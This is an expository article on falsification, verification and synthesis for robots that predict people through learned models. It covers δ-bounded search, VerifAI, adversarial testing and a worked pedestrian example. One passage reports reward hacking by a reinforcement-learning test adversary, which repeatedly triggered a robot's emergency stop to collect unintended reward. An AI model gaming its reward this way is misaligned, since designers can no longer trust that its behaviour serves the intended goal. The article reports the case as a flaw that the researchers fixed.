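# Verification and falsification for the safety of robots that rely on learned models of people

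## How a robot uses a learned model of a person, and what it means to check it

Falsification is a search for a case in which an automated system fails. Verification is a proof that the system does not fail in any of a stated set of cases. Researchers have applied one or both to cruise control, pacemakers and insulin pumps. Both are harder when the outcome also depends on a person, because engineers can't write down equations for a driver as they can for a motor.

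A *human-robot system* is a machine and one or more people whose actions jointly determine what happens, such as an automated car and the driver in the next lane, or a robotic wheelchair and the person in it. The machine usually needs to predict what the person will do. *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) describes two ways to get a model for this. An expert can write the model by hand and treat whatever is uncertain as if an adversary controlled it, which can make the machine extremely cautious. Or the designers can fit a model to recordings of people, but the fitted model is never exactly right, and a controller that is safe when the prediction holds may cause a crash when it doesn't.

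### The loop between robot and person

In that paper's running example, a white automated car tries to change lanes on a road it shares with an orange car driven by a person. According to the fitted model, the person wants to avoid a crash and will follow trajectory A, on which the lane change is safe. The white car starts to move over, but the person then takes trajectory B, which differs only slightly from A, and the two cars are on course to collide.

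Time in this scene advances in short steps. The joint state x holds the position, heading and speed of both cars. At each step the robot applies an action u_R and the person applies an action u_H, each a combination of steering and acceleration, and the two together produce the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

The function f describes the dynamics, or physics, of the two cars. In the simulations of Sadigh and colleagues, it is very simple: each car is a point that moves along its heading at its current speed, steering turns the heading, and friction slightly reduces the speed. Almost all the difficulty comes from u_H, which the robot neither controls nor knows in advance. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) starts from the same equation for a car and a person crossing a road.

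The robot plans over a short horizon of N steps, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Control engineers call this *model predictive control*. It keeps the computation manageable and lets the robot correct a wrong prediction about the person at the next observation. But if the robot detects its mistake when the gap between them is already shorter than its braking distance, a new plan can't stop it in time.

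### Planning around a predicted response

One cautious approach is to predict the other car's path and stay out of it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argued that this makes automated cars defensive and hard for others to read, because it ignores that drivers react to what the automated car does. For example, a driver usually slows down when a car merges in front of them. The 2016 planner, which the 2019 paper also uses, takes these reactions into account when choosing the car's actions.

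It needs two reward functions, which are formulas that give a higher number to outcomes an agent prefers. R_R is the robot's reward, added up over the horizon, and covers things like completing the lane change and not colliding. R_H is the learned reward of the person. For any candidate robot plan u_R, the planner predicts that the person will choose the best response:

û_H(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

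It then picks the robot plan that scores best once that response is taken into account:

u_R = the plan that maximises R_R(x, u_R, û_H(x, u_R))

So there is one optimisation inside another. To judge a plan such as "move over now" or "wait two seconds", the planner first has to work out how the orange car's driver would respond. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that covers the whole approach, shows how to avoid trying plans one by one. At the person's best response the gradient of R_H is zero, and differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the response changes with the robot's plan. An ordinary gradient method can then improve the plan in close to real time.

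The robot and the driver are in a game where each tries to anticipate the other. The planner simplifies this game by assuming that the driver can guess the robot's next few moves and only responds to them. Sadigh makes this simplification because solving the full game is computationally intractable for continuous actions, and because people don't work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday driving. Sadigh concedes that the simplification would not work well against an adversarial driver.

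The assumption held only partly for real people in a simulator study with ten licensed drivers. The robot planned to slow them down by merging in front of them, and they drove significantly slower than in the control condition, but their speeds did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. A model of that quality is clearly useful for influencing people. Safety is a harder test because this planner relies on the model more than a defensive one does. If the other driver fails to brake, a car that has already merged in front may be hit, whereas a car that waits behind loses little.

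### Learning the person's reward

The reward R_H comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of using recorded paths of cars on freeway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver trades safety against speed when merging.

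Sadigh and colleagues assume that the person's reward at each step is a weighted sum, r_H = w · φ, where φ is a list of hand-written features and w holds one weight for each. There are five features:

- distance to the boundaries of the road
- distance to the middle of the lane
- heading, compared with the direction of the road
- speed, which the dissertation writes as the squared difference from the speed limit
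- distance to other vehicles.

The distance features follow a bell curve, so they matter a lot close up and hardly at all far away. For other vehicles, the dissertation stretches the curve along the robot car's heading. Being three metres behind that car therefore counts for more than being three metres to its side.

What remains is to find the weights. People don't repeat themselves exactly, so the method, *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person as noisily rational. Every sequence of actions is possible, and the probability of a sequence grows exponentially with its reward:

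P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, u_R, v)) dv

The integral over all action sequences v that the person could have chosen makes the probabilities add up to one. If one sequence has a reward one unit higher than another, the model makes it about 2.7 times as likely. If the reward is three units higher, it is about 20 times as likely. Fitting then chooses the weights w that make the recorded demonstrations most probable.

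The fitted model is a probability distribution over the person's responses, and trajectory B may well have substantial probability. The planner uses only the most probable response, trajectory A, so the plan doesn't account for B.

A learned model also depends on its training data. For the dissertation, Sadigh recorded a single driver in a simulator, among automated cars on precomputed routes. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same maximum-entropy method to recordings of real highway traffic. Other models predict actions directly, without learning a reward. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains such a model on real pedestrian data that contains no robot actions, so the model does not capture what people do differently around a robot.

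### Why the model is wrong

Sadigh and colleagues trace the model's errors to its data, its assumptions and differences between people. A limited set of demonstrations leaves out many situations, and near-collisions are presumably among the rarest.

More data would not correct a wrong assumption about the form of the reward. The true reward may not be a weighted sum of features, or the designers may have forgotten a feature that matters. If a driver cares about keeping their place in the queue and no feature measures that, no choice of the five weights will represent the driver's reward correctly.

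Finally, the robot meets a particular person, who may not resemble the people in the data. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that robots of a given type are much alike, whereas no model of a "typical" human exists. The same person's behavior also changes over time. Drivers get tired or look at their phones, and people grow less careful around machines as they get used to them.

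A safety analysis therefore has to allow for people who don't behave as the model predicts. Sadigh and colleagues do this by assuming that the true reward differs from the learned one by at most an error bound δ.

### Saying what counts as failure

"Drive safely" is too vague to check a controller against. Checking requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid, such as "for the next ten seconds, the cars stay more than two metres apart". Researchers often write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "at some point" and "until". Choosing a specification takes some care because, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues note, a car that must only avoid collisions can wait at a motorway entrance until nobody is near, which is impractical on a busy road.

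A *safety margin* is a number that shows both whether a run violates the specification and how close it comes to the boundary. It is negative when the specification is violated and larger when the run is further from violation. Hu defines a margin g(x) for each state and scores a run by the lowest value it reaches. Suppose the margin is the gap between the cars minus two metres. If the gap goes from 9 metres to 5, then to 2.5 and back to 6, the run scores 0.5 and only just passes. If the driver takes trajectory B and the gap shrinks to 1.2 metres, the score is −0.8. This second run is a *counterexample*, a concrete run with specific human actions that violates the specification.

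The same idea extends to longer specifications. Sadigh describes the rules for one temporal logic: "always" takes the lowest margin over the period, "at some point" takes the highest, and "both of these" takes the lower of the two. In the 2019 experiments, the robot's own reward serves as the margin, with values below zero corresponding to a collision. Using the reward is convenient, but it also counts progress and road rules, so it measures danger less precisely than a margin built for the purpose.

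Failure can also become unavoidable before it happens. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The *safe set* therefore contains only the states from which some robot policy can avoid failure whatever the person does within the *human behaviour set*, the human actions that the designers have decided to guard against. In Hu's road-crossing example, the human behaviour set includes speeds of up to 2 metres per second along one axis and 0.75 along the other for a pedestrian, and up to 8 metres per second for someone on a Segway.

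While the robot is running, a *safety filter* checks each action the planner proposes. It allows the action if the next state will stay in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes a different one. In the lane change, the planner could keep assuming that the orange car's driver will yield, and the filter would intervene only when the white car would be unable to avoid a collision if that assumption were wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs in practice: up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, a corrective action the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's own computation fails.

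### Three questions about a controller

Take a specification and a human behaviour set as given. There are then three different things to ask:

- *Falsification*: for this controller, is there some human behaviour in the set that leads to a violation?
- *Verification*: for this controller, does every human behaviour in the set leave the specification satisfied?
- *Synthesis*: is there a controller for which every human behaviour in the set leaves the specification satisfied, and if so, what is it?

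The definitions of falsification and verification follow *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, which also lets the starting state vary. A yes to one question is a no to the other, so one counterexample settles both. But if a falsifier finds no counterexample in a million simulated runs, both questions remain open, because the next run might produce one. They also remain open if a verifier fails to complete its proof, because the system may be unsafe or the proof method may be too weak.

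The exception is a search that provably covers the whole set. If such a search finds no counterexample, none exists, so the search is a verification. For a small finite set, a computer can try everything. But even if the orange car's driver had only five steering positions and five levels of acceleration, ten time steps would allow about 95 trillion sequences, and real steering also takes all the values in between. Covering those values requires an argument that the margin can't drop below zero between the tested points, or a method such as reachability analysis, which computes with whole sets of states instead of single runs. This takes a lot of computation. *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, a survey of methods that only sample a system's behaviour, notes that formal verification often has difficulty with large problems because it must consider every possible execution.

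By this standard, the method of Sadigh and colleagues is falsification, despite the word "verifying" in the paper's title. The method searches for human actions that cause a collision, and failing to find any would not by itself prove that none exist.

Synthesis is more demanding than either, because it must produce a single controller that copes with every behaviour in the set, though that controller may react to what the person does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank synthesis as the approach that needs the most computation and the coarsest simplification of the real system. Testing can handle far more realistic systems but gives no formal guarantee. Sadigh treats one form of synthesis as a two-player game between the robot and its surroundings, in which a winning strategy for the robot is a correct controller. Sometimes no such strategy exists. In one driving example from Sadigh's dissertation,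 another vehicle blocks the automated car's view and path, so no fully automatic controller can meet the specification and the car has to hand control to its human driver.

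## Searching for human behaviour that makes the robot fail

A falsifier is a program that looks for counterexamples by running the robot against simulated people. It works in a loop:

1. Describe the person's behaviour with a list of numbers, such as a walking speed and a turning rate for each time step.
2. Choose values for these numbers, and simulate the robot and the person together.
3. Compute the safety margin of the run.
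4. If the margin is negative, report the run as a counterexample and stop. Otherwise, use the margin to choose new values and go back to step 2.

The numbers in step 1 limit what the falsifier can find. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021) tested an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a suitable distance from the one in front, in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*. Their scenarios consist of the car's starting speed, the starting gap, and the acceleration of the car in front during each of several intervals. No search over these numbers will find a crash in which a third car cuts into the gap. Adding numbers for a third car would make it possible to find that crash, but would give the falsifier a much larger space to search.

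The margin matters most in step 4, because it lets the falsifier distinguish between safe runs. A run that came within half a metre of the limit is a better place to continue from than one that stayed seven metres away, but the two would look the same if the simulator only reported "safe" or "unsafe". Favrin and colleagues turn the margin ρ into a reward of exp(−ρ), so a margin of 2 gives a reward of 0.14, a margin of 0 gives 1 and a margin of −1 gives 2.7. A reinforcement-learning agent then learns to choose scenarios with higher rewards.

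Realistic simulations can be slow, particularly if they generate camera images. To run fewer of them, Favrin and colleagues first search for failures in a simple model of the car and its controller, which takes little computing time. A learning agent then searches the full simulation, starting from those failures, and earns extra reward when the result is worse than the simple model predicted. In their test, the combination found violations with a higher reward than either method did alone.

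### VerifAI

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a falsification toolkit of the same name from the University of California, Berkeley. The user supplies a simulator, the robot's code, a specification and a description of the surroundings, usually written in Scenic, a language for scenes with random elements. For example, a Scenic program can place a car somewhere in a lane and have a second car cross its path at 7 to 10 metres per second. Each sample from the program fixes one position and one speed.

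VerifAI searches over properties such as the positions, speeds and colours of objects. The simulator produces the images, so the search doesn't have to deal with individual pixels even if the robot uses a camera.

Uniform random sampling chooses each sample without using earlier results, and so does a Halton sequence, which spreads the samples evenly over the space. Cross-entropy sampling gradually shifts towards values that gave low margins. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the margin and samples where that model predicts a violation or is very uncertain.

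In one example, an automated car has to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 metres. The falsifier can vary where the objects stand, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the automated car. It found that the network misses the cones when the car behind them is orange. The lane change then starts too late, and the automated car crashes into the broken-down one. Engineers writing tests by hand might well not have tried different colours.

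VerifAI stores counterexamples in a table with one column for each feature. If most failures share a value in some column, such as the colour orange, that value is a clue to their cause.

A second example recreates a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, between an automated car going straight and a person turning left. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. Dreossi and colleagues varied the starting positions to find out how early a warning from a "smart intersection" would have to reach the automated car. The turning car always tried to follow an ideal left-turn path, so the test varied where the human driver started but not how they drove.

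Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, extended VerifAI to run simulations in parallel and to search for violations of several requirements at once, with the requirements ranked by priority. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used these features to test two driving agents, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents, which they reconstructed from collision reports published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The falsifier ran 30 samples per scenario at about 20 seconds each. Running these one after another would take about 38 hours for each agent.

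Between 76.6% and 99.3% of the samples were counterexamples, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. A sample counts as a counterexample if the car breaks any of 19 rules, including those on passenger comfort and staying near the centre of the lane, so these percentages are not crash rates.

The benchmark also has an error value that weights broken rules by priority. Breaking a rule adds 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the total is scaled so that breaking every rule gives 1. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based agent's average error value rose from 0.127 in common traffic to 0.470 in near-accidents. The share of counterexamples rose much less, from 76.6% to 99.3%, because it was already high.

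### Training an adversary to play the person

The samplers above choose all their numbers before a run begins. Testers can instead train an adversary that controls the person during the run and can react to the robot. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* for a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The robot's controller predicts where a nearby worker will walk and plans around the prediction. As a second safeguard, laser scanners can stop the robot when they detect an obstacle.

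The adversary controls the worker's movements, choosing at each step a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. The researchers tried three starting positions and three scanner settings, with up to 20,000 attempts in each test run. The better of their two adversaries caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one case it learned to exploit a gap between the areas the scanners cover.

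The adversaries did not find many more kinds of collision than random movement did. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types by features such as direction and speed. When the worker and robot started head-on and the scanners had a short range, adversaries and random movement each found five of the nine types. A long list of counterexamples may therefore come from only a few flaws.

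The weaker adversary had a badly chosen reward. Over an attempt, it accumulated 100 to 200 points for each step in a collision, up to one point for each step close to the moving robot, and nothing for being close to a stopped robot. The adversary often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot would restart, and repeat this until time ran out. This is *reward hacking*, in which a learning system finds a way to earn reward that its designers did not intend.

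The researchers fixed this by rewarding only the highest risk reached at any moment of the attempt. They found no further reward hacking, and computing time fell by 19% to 61%. A safety margin for "always" likewise depends only on the closest in a series of near misses.

### Why an unrestricted search finds absurd people

The search loop rewards only low margins, so simulated drivers don't try to avoid injury as real drivers do unless the designers add that goal. Without it, ramming the robot is often the easiest way to reach a negative margin.

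Huck and colleagues had to manually rule out collisions where the worker walks into a stationary robot or runs into a moving one from behind. Their randomly moving workers also walked into walls so often that the researchers had to prevent this to make the comparison fair.

Sadigh and colleagues point out that a large enough deviation from the learned human model can usually cause a failure. If the simulated person may do anything, the falsifier will nearly always find a failure, so finding one is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the robot.

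*SPHINX* (2026) describes generating difficult traffic scenes as optimisation over a structured and realistic set of scenarios. Researchers restrict that set in different ways. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) rewards collisions and near misses but penalises unnatural driving. *ScenePilot* (2026) steers its adversary away from crashes that no driver could have avoided.

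Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, take the restriction from data. They train a model on recorded traffic that ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how probable each one is as a driver's next move. At every step, the adversary has to choose from the most probable few. Its success depends heavily on how many that is:

| Moves allowed at each step | Scenarios with a collision | Divergence from recorded speeds |
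|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 0.517 |

The last column compares the distribution of the adversary's speeds with that of real drivers, and zero means the two are identical. Going from 10 moves to 20 produces many more collisions with almost no loss of realism. Going from 20 to 100 adds few collisions and makes the driving much less natural, so Cui and colleagues chose 20.

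Limiting each step separately still allows strange behaviour over a whole run. Suppose the twentieth move on the list is always a fifth as probable as the first. An adversary that picks it ten times in a row follows a path about ten million times less probable than the most likely one, although each step is within the limit.

### Limiting the person by the learned reward

Sadigh and colleagues limit the whole action sequence at once, using the learned human model that the robot already has. They assume that the person maximises some true reward R†, which nobody knows but which is always within δ of the learned reward R_H:

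|R_H(x, u_R, u_H) − R†(x, u_R, u_H)| < δ for every state and all action sequences

R† need not be a weighted sum of features. The robot still chooses its plan, written u_R* below, using R_H. The falsifier then looks for the human actions u_H that

minimise R_R(x, u_R*, u_H)

subject to: u_H is the best response to u_R* under some R† within δ of R_H

As before, the robot's reward R_R serves as the safety margin. The method doesn't depend on how the robot arrived at its plan, so the plan could also come from a neural network.

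The difficulty is the phrase "some R†", because a computer can't go through every possible reward function. The main theorem in the paper replaces the constraint with one that mentions only the learned reward:

R_H(x, u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

Here R_H* is the learned reward of the predicted response û_H, the highest the person can get given the robot's plan. The computer can now check whether an action sequence is allowed by evaluating R_H only once.

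In the lane-change example, suppose trajectory A, the predicted one, has a learned reward of 1.00 and trajectory B has 0.85. If δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.80, so the falsifier may use B but not a trajectory with a learned reward of 0.75.

### Why the limit is 2δ

The proof has to show that the two constraints allow exactly the same action sequences. The state and the robot's plan stay fixed throughout, so the formulas below leave them out.

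First, take any u_H that is the best response under some R† within δ of R_H. Then:

1. R_H(u_H) > R†(u_H) − δ, because the two rewards differ by less than δ.
2. R†(u_H) ≥ R†(û_H), because no response has a higher true reward than u_H.
3. R†(û_H) > R_H(û_H) − δ, again because the two rewards differ by less than δ.

Putting these together gives R_H(u_H) > R_H(û_H) − 2δ. Since R_H(û_H) is R_H*, this is the new constraint. The factor is two because the learned reward can be wrong about both sequences. It may undervalue B and overvalue A by almost 0.1 each, which is enough to reverse any difference smaller than 0.2.

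For the other direction, take any u_H with R_H(u_H) > R_H* − 2δ. The task is to find a reward within δ of R_H under which u_H is the best response. Sadigh and colleagues construct one:

R†(u_H) = R_H(u_H) + δ

R†(v) = R_H(v) − δ for every other action sequence v

The first line and the assumption about u_H give R†(u_H) > R_H* − δ. No sequence has a learned reward above R_H*, so R†(v) is at most R_H* − δ. Therefore u_H has a higher true reward than every alternative, which completes the proof.

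The assumption requires R† to differ from R_H by less than δ, but this R† differs by exactly δ. Repeating the construction with a slightly smaller δ fixes this, because u_H exceeds the limit by some positive amount and so still satisfies the constraint for that smaller value.

The constructed reward is higher than the learned reward at one action sequence and lower everywhere else. In the example, B rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and A falls to 0.90, so a person with this reward prefers B. But a trajectory that differs from B by a millimetre and has the same learned reward would have a true reward of only 0.75. The millimetre changes the true reward by 0.20, far more than it would for any real driver.

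The δ bound therefore allows implausible people, and the theorem depends on including them. If R† had to be smooth, the falsifier might have fewer sequences to choose from, and it might take a larger δ to produce a collision. A counterexample from this method shows that the δ bound doesn't rule out a collision, but it doesn't show whether a real driver would ever act that way.

However, the actions themselves may be ordinary. Under the maximum-entropy model used to learn R_H, a sequence whose reward is 2δ below the best is exp(−2δ) times as likely as the predicted one. If δ = 0.1 and R_H keeps the scale it had when it was fitted, every sequence the falsifier may use is at least exp(−0.2) ≈ 82% as likely as the predicted response.

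The bound is rather strict in this respect. A sequence whose reward is one unit below the best is still 37% as likely as the predicted one, yet it falls well outside the limit. The method allows for people who perfectly maximise a slightly different reward, but leaves out much of the random variation that the learned model predicts.

### Estimating the error bound

To choose δ, Sadigh and colleagues show a person two trajectories, A and B, and ask which one they prefer. Let Δ be the error of the learned reward on a trajectory, meaning the true reward minus the learned one. If the person prefers A, then A has the higher true reward:

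R_H(A) + Δ_A > R_H(B) + Δ_B

Rearranging puts the unknown errors on one side and the learned rewards on the other:

Δ_A − Δ_B > R_H(B) − R_H(A)

χ denotes the left side and R the right side. The robot's designers can compute R, so each answer shows whether χ is above or below a known number. If the learned model rates B far above A but the person still picks A, the model must be badly wrong about A, B or both.

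The method treats the errors as independent random draws from a single distribution, and estimates the distribution of χ from the person's answers. It sorts the M comparisons by R, from lowest to highest, and defines p_i as the probability that χ is less than R_i. These probabilities can't decrease along the list, because any χ below one R_i is also below every higher one. The method then chooses the p_i that make the answers most probable, by maximising the product of (1 − p_i) over the answers that put χ above R_i and p_i over the answers that put it below, subject to p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ … ≤ p_M.

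Here is a made-up example with five comparisons:

| R | Answer | Best p on its own | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | + | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | − | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | + | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | − | 1 | 1 |

Fitted separately, the third and fourth answers would give probabilities of 1 and then 0, but the probabilities can't decrease. The best fit therefore gives both the same value p. Their joint probability is then p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. In general, when comparisons share a value, that value is the fraction of − answers among them.

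With 100 comparisons, someone still has to work out which ones belong together. Sadigh and colleagues do this by drawing a path on a grid. The path starts at (0, 0) and goes one step right for each + and one step up for each −. In the example it passes through (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1) and ends at (3, 2).

A string pulled tight underneath the path would trace the lower part of the path's *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. The string runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (3, 1), then to (3, 2). Each straight piece is one group, and its probability is the distance up divided by the sum of the distances up and across. That gives 0 for the first two comparisons, 0.5 for the next two and 1 for the last.

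If the path dipped below one of these pieces, splitting the group there and giving the earlier part a lower probability than the later part would fit the answers better. Sorting takes time proportional to M log M and the remaining steps take time proportional to M, so the method remains fast with many comparisons.

The last step is to choose δ large enough that |χ| exceeds 2δ with probability less than ε, the tolerated error. In the example, setting δ to 0.1 gives an estimated 50% chance that |χ| exceeds 0.2. Raising δ to 0.2 lowers the estimated chance of exceeding 2δ to zero, but an estimate based on five answers isn't very reliable.

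The designers don't need to work out the distribution of Δ first, even though δ is a bound on a single error. The theorem compares u_H only with û_H, so it is enough to bound the learned reward's error in the *difference* between two trajectories, which χ measures.

A bigger problem with using a quantile is that the theorem assumes the bound holds for every trajectory, while the estimate only covers a typical pair of trajectories from the comparisons. The falsifier searches for collisions rather than typical trajectories, and the learned reward may well be less accurate there because data is scarce.

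### Results for a lane change and an intersection

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the lane change discussed above and on a manoeuvre in which the white car crosses an intersection as the orange car approaches. Each search took an average of 0.25 seconds on an ordinary processor.

| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the learned reward | no collision | no collision |
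| Riskier, but still no collision | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.015 |
| Example with a collision | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.05 |
| Smallest δ at which the search finds a failure | 0.11 | 0.025 |

The intersection manoeuvre is much more fragile than the lane change. Under the maximum-entropy model, again assuming that R_H keeps its scale, the actions that cause the collision are about 95% as likely as the ones the robot planned for, compared with about 80% for the lane change.

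The authors then collected 100 comparisons and chose δ = 0.1. At that value, the search finds a collision at the intersection but not in the lane change. The lane change passes by only 0.01, and the authors give no margin of error for their estimate of δ.

Their confidence in this value is also unclear. They report it "for confidence level of ε = 0.74", but they define ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level. Sadigh's dissertation uses the same wording. If 0.74 is the tolerated error, up to 74% of trajectory pairs could break the bound. If it is the confidence level, up to 26% could, which is still far too many for a safety guarantee.

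The search shows that *some* reward within the threshold distance of the learned one leads to a collision, but other rewards at the same distance or further away may be harmless. It therefore doesn't support Sadigh and colleagues' claim that collision avoidance will fail for any human model at least 0.11 away from the learned one. For instance, adding 1 to the learned reward of every trajectory gives a reward at a distance of 1, nine times the threshold. But a person with that reward ranks all trajectories exactly as the learned model does, so they drive as the robot predicts.

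### Limits of the search

Each search covers a single starting state. Moving the orange car back a few metres could change the threshold, and the only way to find out is to search again. A search takes a quarter of a second, which is fast enough to try thousands of starting states but not all of them. Eight numbers describe the two cars, because each car has two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Trying ten values of each number would take 100 million searches, or about 289 days of computing.

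The robot's plan also stays fixed for the whole horizon. A real robot replans after every step, so it might see the orange car drifting towards it and brake in time. Some counterexamples would then disappear. A search over one horizon may also miss failures that develop over several rounds of planning. VerifAI avoids this limitation by running the actual controller throughout the simulation, but each run in the tests by Chang and colleagues took about 20 seconds.

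Another weakness is that the optimiser may stop at a *local optimum*, a sequence that is worse for the robot than all similar ones but not the worst overall. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that this happened at the intersection, where the graph of the robot's reward against δ has bumps. With an exact search, the graph could never go up, because raising δ only gives the person more options and so cannot improve the robot's worst outcome.

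Local optima cast doubt on the lane-change result but not on the collision at the intersection. That collision is a concrete sequence of actions, so it is a counterexample however the optimiser found it. In the lane change, the optimiser found no collision at δ = 0.1, but it may have missed one. The true threshold could therefore be lower than 0.11, and if it were even slightly lower, the lane change would also fail at δ = 0.1. Starting the optimiser from many different points would make a miss less likely but would not rule it out.

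Finally, the estimate of δ comes from what people say they prefer. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that this can differ from the reward people pursue when they drive, but consider it a reasonable substitute for that reward when the purpose is falsification. A driver might choose the trajectory with the larger gap when asked, but follow closely when late for work. The comparisons would miss this, and δ could be too small. It could also be too large if the learned reward predicts the person's driving well but doesn't match the preferences they state when watching trajectories on a screen.

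## Why finding counterexamples does not make a controller safe

At the end of the dissertation's chapter on the δ-bounded search, Sadigh writes that "falsification is not enough for the design of safe controllers". The closing chapter describes an open challenge: using the search's counterexamples while the robot is running to make its controller robust to people who behave differently from the model.

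Sadigh gives little argument for the claim before moving on to synthesis. At least five arguments support it, and some are much stronger than others. A small example helps to test them because we can calculate the right answer with simple arithmetic.

### A person beside the road

A car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a person is standing 2 metres from its path. The person can walk at 2 m/s, may step out at any moment, and may then stop in the path. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². To keep the arithmetic simple, the car has no length and can't swerve or speed up.

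When the person steps out, the car can avoid a collision by passing first or by stopping. The person takes one second to reach the car's path, and the car covers 10 metres in that time, so it passes first if it is within 10 metres of the crossing point. The car travels 5 metres while it reacts and 10 metres while it brakes, so it can stop in time only if it is at least 15 metres away. Between 10 and 15 metres, it can do neither. At 12 metres, for example, the car has 7 metres left when the brakes engage, and it hits the person at about 5.5 m/s.

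Stopping within those 7 metres would take a deceleration of about 7.1 m/s², which these brakes can't deliver. The car has to slow down beforehand, while the person is still standing at the roadside. Let v be the car's speed and T the time the person needs to reach the path. Then the car

- passes first if its distance is at most vT
- can stop if its distance is at least 0.5v + v²/10.

These two ranges leave no gap if vT ≥ 0.5v + v²/10, which simplifies to v ≤ 10(T − 0.5). With T = 1, the highest safe speed is 5 m/s. A car that starts braking 15 metres from the crossing point has slowed to 5 m/s when it is 7.5 metres away, which is early enough.

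This speed depends heavily on how fast the person can walk:

| Fastest walking speed | Time to reach the path | Highest safe speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 s | 15 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 8.3 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 1 s | 5 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 0.67 s | 1.7 m/s |
| 4 m/s | 0.5 s | none |

Someone running at 4 m/s reaches the path just as the car begins to brake. The car's original speed of 10 m/s is safe if nobody walks faster than 1 m/s. Huck and colleagues let their simulated factory worker walk at up to 1.5 m/s, while Hu allows a pedestrian 2 m/s along one axis. In this example, the difference between those two assumptions changes the maximum safe driving speed by 3.3 m/s. Neither a search nor a proof can establish which assumption is right, because both start from a set of human behaviours that somebody has chosen.

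### What a search can miss

Suppose a tester has the person step out when the car is 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 metres away. At 10 m/s the car passes all five tests, because it hits the person only if they step out when it is between 10 and 15 metres away. Testing at smaller intervals would find these collisions, but the range of distances that leads to a collision shrinks as the car slows down. At 6 m/s it runs only from 6 to 6.6 metres. Testing at every whole metre therefore finds no collisions at either 6 m/s or 5 m/s, although of these two speeds only 5 m/s is safe.

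A falsifier that uses the safety margin would do better. At 10 m/s, the car stops 5 metres short of the person when it starts 20 metres away, and 1 metre short when it starts 16 metres away, so the search can follow the falling margin towards the failures. In a problem this small, the argument is weak against a competent falsifier.

This concern is stronger when the search space is large and following the safety margin leads the search to a dead end. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) describe a language model that writes traffic scenes in which two cars squeeze the car under test. The model adjusts the scene until the tested car brakes just in time to avoid a collision, then keeps producing similar near misses. They add a second, more capable language model that redirects the first when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving. In their simulations,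 about 91% of the resulting scenes ended in a collision.

Even a good search for counterexamples may not show whether a system is safe. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the tool DTFAL found violations in 33 of 37 benchmark problems. The results don't show whether the other four systems were safe or had violations that DTFAL missed. Random tests can bound how often failures occur, but only for people who behave like the ones in the tests.

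### From a failure to a remedy

A counterexample shows that the robot failed, but not what it should have done.

Suppose the car's controller brakes whenever someone steps out. A falsifier finds two collisions, one starting from 12 metres and the other from 9.5. In both, the car brakes but still hits the person. From 9.5 metres, the car should have kept going, because it would have passed 0.05 seconds before the person arrived. From 12 metres, failing to brake would have raised the impact speed from 5.5 m/s to 10 m/s. The car's mistake in that case was to approach a person at the roadside too fast earlier on. If the falsifier doesn't vary the approach speed, its results won't reveal that mistake.

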